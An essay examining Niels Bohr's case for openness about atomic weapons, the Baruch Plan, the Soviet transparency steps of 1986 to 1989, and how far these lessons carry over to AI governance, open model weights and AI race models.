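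The Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to a US Energy Department history on OSTI. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate, largely because Congress would accept him. The Baruch Plan, which he presented on 14 June 1946, kept the international authority but threatened violators with swift and certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

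The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would hand over their plants and bombs only in later stages. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far its atomic work had progressed or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have seen the survey and then withdrawn.

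Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given them up in return for other countries' promise not to build any.

The public quarrel focused on the veto, but the order of steps probably mattered more. Under any voting rule, only the threat of war could have stopped a great power from breaking the agreement.

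The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files that show Moscow making some concessions that autumn. The physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection to verify that states kept their promises. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But his bomb project was running at full speed, and the files are also consistent with an effort to look reasonable while denying America any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

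In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure "overdetermined" because it had so many causes that removing one, such as the confusion in Washington, would probably not have saved the talks. They see the trade-off between transparency and security as the hardest obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them Soviet weaknesses and possible targets, and Stalin would have seen that as a threat to the state's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in late 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

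Their verdict on 1945 and 1946 does not automatically apply to 1944. By the time Baruch spoke, the United States had destroyed two cities, Stalin had begun his crash programme, and the former allies were quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran. Baruch also asked the weaker side to open up first, whereas Bohr wanted the stronger side to make the first move. Bohr had warned that a late approach would look like coercion, and the outcome is consistent with his warning, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that Stalin would have refused at any time.

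Two of the obstacles already existed in 1944, though. Stalin was hostile to foreign inspectors, and inspection risked exposing a weaker country. These obstacles make it unlikely that Bohr's approach would have led to international control. It might have left Stalin with one fewer grievance in August 1945, and since he already knew of the project, the attempt would have risked little. These are reasonable grounds for making the offer, but they fall well short of showing that Roosevelt and Churchill wasted a chance to prevent the arms race.

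### The Soviet openings of 1986 to 1989

Forty years after the Baruch Plan, a Soviet government did open some of its most secret military sites. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and that August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. The physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that American officials suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan. In October von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Bohr's birth. Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions.

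*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) traces the idea from there. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to monitor both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began installing three stations around the Soviet site. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later. The teams set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which would help them recognise a small nuclear test.

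In 1987 Velikhov took American members of Congress and journalists to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said the radar broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which allowed early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards. The worse American fear was that it would direct a missile defence, but the visitors found it poorly suited to that, because its wavelength was too long and its building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. They also confirmed that it was an early-warning radar in a place the treaty did not allow. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to pull the radar down.

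The Black Sea experiment of 5 July 1989 dealt more directly with the trade-off that had caused earlier talks to fail. The Soviets wanted limits on American cruise missiles at sea, but American negotiators said nobody could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. Velikhov borrowed the cruiser *Slava*, with a nuclear-armed missile aboard, for a day of tests. A helicopter carrying a Soviet neutron detector picked up the warhead from up to 70 metres away. A government could therefore let others check for a warhead without letting them take it apart.

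At the Open World Conference, von Hippel concluded from these episodes that "Bohr was right" and that serious disarmament needs openness to build trust. He took part in most of them and had good reason to value them, but the order of events suggests that political change came first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests because Moscow would not accept up to five inspections a year. By 1986, the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to end the arms race and who listened to Velikhov.

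Openness then had effects, but they were slow and uneven. In August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American nuclear tests if the Soviets did the same. President Reagan never joined the Soviet moratorium, and the Senate did not pass a similar measure until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

These cases support a narrower claim than von Hippel's. A government that already wants to stop racing can use openness to prove it, and can win over some of its opponents abroad. The cases give little support to Bohr's hope that an offer from the leading power would make a closed state want to open, because the more secretive side moved first and Gorbachev had his own reasons. The change also didn't last. At the same conference, the journalist Matilde Kimer described the transparency of the Gorbachev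 years as a window that had slowly turned into "one-way tinted glass", with the Russian state watching its citizens more closely while they could see less of it.

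## How do writers on AI governance use Bohr, and does the comparison hold?

Specialists in AI governance who cite Bohr mostly mean his appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. The people who apply the Open Letter to AI are mainly Danish scientists, scholars and politicians, and they usually cite it in defence of open research. In 1944 Bohr wanted a confidential approach to one ally, the Soviet Union, whereas in the 1950 letter he wanted openness about almost everything among all countries.

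Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI, put Bohr's July 1944 memorandum first in their list of plans for international control. They note that he gave no specifics about stages, verification, raw materials or what to do with existing plants and weapons. They call the July memorandum his most detailed statement, although his March 1945 memorandum has more about controls.

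The philosopher Toby Ord views the plan more favorably. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he calls it a promising way to avoid a cold war and argues that in hindsight it had little downside, because Soviet spies already had access to the technology. He leaves open whether it would have worked and whether it was wise given what people knew in 1944. But he describes Bohr as wanting to share "the weapon" with the Soviets and make them partners in developing it, which goes well beyond what Bohr proposed in his memoranda. Readers could wrongly conclude that Bohr set a precedent for giving a rival an advanced AI model, when his proposal at most supports telling a rival that the model exists.

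*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It doesn't mention Bohr's letter, but it cites his earlier appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control of atomic energy. Hatz uses these appeals to show that people have seriously proposed radical controls before, so researchers today can propose an international monopoly over computing power. Bohr is an odd choice for this argument because Churchill rejected his appeal. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report would serve better because it shaped official policy. Hatz also groups Bohr's appeals with the 1946 plans, as if he too had wanted an international body to take over all dangerous atomic work.

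Some writers on AI governance don't mention Bohr even when they discuss related topics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), for example, covers secrecy, arms races and the Baruch Plan.

Bohr's letter was the subject of the Open World Conference, held in Copenhagen in November 2025 to mark the letter's 75th anniversary. The physicist Klaus Mølmer said he had reread it with quantum technology, AI and genetics in place of nuclear technology, and found that long passages still fitted. He added that the threats from these technologies were less imminent than nuclear missiles and very different in nature. His main complaint was that mistrustful politicians were breaking up international research.

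In *History proved him right* (2025), Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, told the conference that Bohr's thoughts were as relevant to AI as to the atomic age. But she also said that countries were right to protect their data and research, and recommended opening up to "trusted partners". That may be sensible research policy, but Bohr wanted openness between governments that distrusted each other, because they were the ones likely to start an arms race.

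Ole Wæver drew the most careful lesson, that nobody can know in advance whether openness about a technology will make the world safer. He thought someone has to work out for each field whether the danger grows as more people get the technology or whether transparency reduces it. That means asking whether a crisis would tempt anyone to strike first and whether rivals would keep building over the longer term.

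The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters has collected the conference contributions in *Open World?* (2026), which Agenda Bookshop's listing dated to 1 November 2026. Cottey's earlier article *Openness and stability* (2016), published in the journal AI & Society, extends Bohr's argument from security to social stability in general, but it is not about AI.

### Four things called openness

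At the same conference, Rebecca Slayton distinguished four meanings of "open" as applied to the internet, and argued that choosing among them also means choosing which vulnerabilities to accept and who gains power. The word is just as ambiguous in AI, where it can mean publishing research or trained models, disclosing what systems can do and what risks they pose, letting other states inspect, or warning a rival before a decisive step. Bohr's text supports some of these meanings much better than others.

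Bohr clearly favoured publishing research, since his 1945 memorandum calls for universal access to scientific discoveries. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, is a harder case. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that others can retrain the model at little cost to get round its safeguards. Licences offer weak protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

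Bohr could recommend sharing the physics because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, and his controls relied on how hard those are to produce. Training an advanced model also takes a great deal of money and equipment, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without needing either. The closest atomic equivalent to releasing weights would be giving away plutonium. Many "open" releases also leave out the training data and code, as Özcan and colleagues point out, so the developer hands over the capability while revealing little about how it was made. Bohr wanted nearly the reverse, with the science shared and the materials controlled. Özcan and colleagues' proposal to release models in tiers according to demonstrated safety is closer to his expert committee, which would have advised on when industry could safely use atomic energy.

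Supporters of open weights can draw a little more from one passage. In 1950 Bohr wrote that medical science too had created means of "extinguishing life on a terrifying scale". Germ weapons require no rare material or giant plant, yet he did not call for secrecy in medicine. He asked for "universal confidence and responsibility", but did not say how anyone would stop a government or group that lacked them.

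The case for disclosing capabilities and risks is stronger. Bohr meant his 1948 offer to let governments "form proper judgment of the actual situation confronting them", and test results or accident reports from AI developers would serve that purpose. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, and that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. They cite as a precedent the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But Hatz cites work by Jeffrey Ding showing that more complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing it therefore required the trust that Bohr hoped openness would create.

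Inspection between states has the firmest basis in Bohr's writing, because the controls in his 1945 memorandum depended on it. An AI equivalent would let foreign inspectors into data centres and chip factories.

Advocates of having a government warn its rival before a decisive step can cite the 1944 approaches, parts of which the letter reproduces. The government might say that it expects to build a system that could upset the balance of power, and propose talks before doing so. Bohr insisted that such a message had to come early. But even an early warning could start a race. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. A message from Roosevelt might similarly have led Stalin to speed up his bomb project.

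### Does transparency slow a race?

Bohr expected rivals to compete less once they knew more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which such knowledge can have the opposite effect.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each one is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with care of 0.7 causes a disaster three times in ten. Teams value winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

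With *n* teams, the level of care depends on what they know, though it can never exceed 1:

- If teams know nobody's capability, even their own, each takes care of *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it takes care of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leader takes care of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took any more, the runner-up would do better by dropping its own precautions and overtaking.

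For two teams, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues stress. But a developer can hardly avoid knowing roughly what it has built, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Disclosure makes no difference in the first row. In the second, where skill matters more than cutting corners, it nearly triples the danger, because a team that learns it is only just ahead stops being careful. In the third, where the teams are less hostile, it makes disaster less likely.

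In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed one of the harsher assumptions, so that a small lead in their model improves a state's chance of winning but need not guarantee victory. They found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but take more risks when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost settles the race.

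These models create a difficulty for Bohr's argument that a leader should seek agreement because its lead would be short. In the models, if rivals can respond only by racing, the most dangerous thing they can discover is that the lead is short. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result for deployment in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a capable and very hostile laggard may use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe.

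However, none of the teams in the Armstrong model can inspect another's precautions, sign a treaty or punish a cheat. The model therefore tests disclosure alone, whereas Bohr's 1944 plan combined disclosure with controls and a guarantee of security. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain closer to Bohr's plan. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both states keep the bargain out of self-interest, but when being first brings large rewards, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Transparency can help to slow a race, but the models give little reason to expect it to do so without an agreement.

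### What has changed since 1944

Governments controlled and paid for early atomic technology, while private companies build most advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list this difference among the reasons to distrust the analogy. Roosevelt and Churchill knew about the work on the bomb and could have told Stalin. A president today can disclose only what companies have revealed to the government, and a company can warn the world on its own.

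AI also has far more commercial uses than atomic energy had in the 1940s. If governments opened every major technical enterprise to inspection, as Bohr wanted, they would expose the trade secrets of much of the economy. Suvorov objected in 1985 that capitalist firms depend on industrial secrets. This was a weak argument against inspecting missile plants, but it is a stronger one against inspecting AI companies.

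Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state can often detect another's nuclear tests from outside, and controlling nuclear materials disrupts little other industry. But people can copy AI software, and chips do not give off radiation. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks the problem could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Focusing on chips would help to detect large training projects, but not to find copies of a finished model.

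The last major difference between nuclear weapons and AI affects Bohr's central premise. Once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so a rival that gains the same ability largely erases the leader's advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically useful. The leader in AI may therefore keep racing even after others reach its earlier position.

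Leads in AI do look short. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues described open-weight models catching up with closed ones in a few months. That comparison leaves out systems that companies have not released, and a brief lead could still matter if AI began to improve itself quickly. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, while others think espionage would soon erase its advantage.

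Hatz summarises further objections from critics of the nuclear analogy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapon, that its future development is uncertain, and that experts disagree about its dangers, whereas nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid past mistakes and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study Bohr, but it doesn't support citing him as evidence that openness would work for AI. That claim requires the two cases to be alike in the relevant ways, and Bohr never got to try openness even with the bomb.

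### Two hypothetical cases

Two hypothetical arrangements come close to things Bohr asked for, but neither includes everything he wanted.

A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would resemble Bohr's proposal in one respect, since he also wanted the leading power to talk directly to its main rival. But the channel would be used after something had gone wrong, while Bohr's warning was meant to come before anything happened. The channel alone would also give neither government a right to check the other's reports. A regular dialogue would be closer to Bohr's 1944 request if the two sides used it to discuss systems they had not yet built.

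Suppose an AI company's model finds a serious weakness in widely used security software. The company announces that the weakness exists but doesn't reveal how to exploit it.

An announcement that left out the method would be much like Bohr's proposal to reveal the bomb project without giving away the designs. It would still be useful, because people who run vulnerable systems could start replacing the software. But rivals would also learn that there was something to find.

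But Bohr wanted a private approach to a rival and an offer of joint control, and a public announcement is neither. Outsiders also could not check the company's claim. Confirmation by the company's own government might reassure an ally, but a rival state would have little reason to trust the company or its government.
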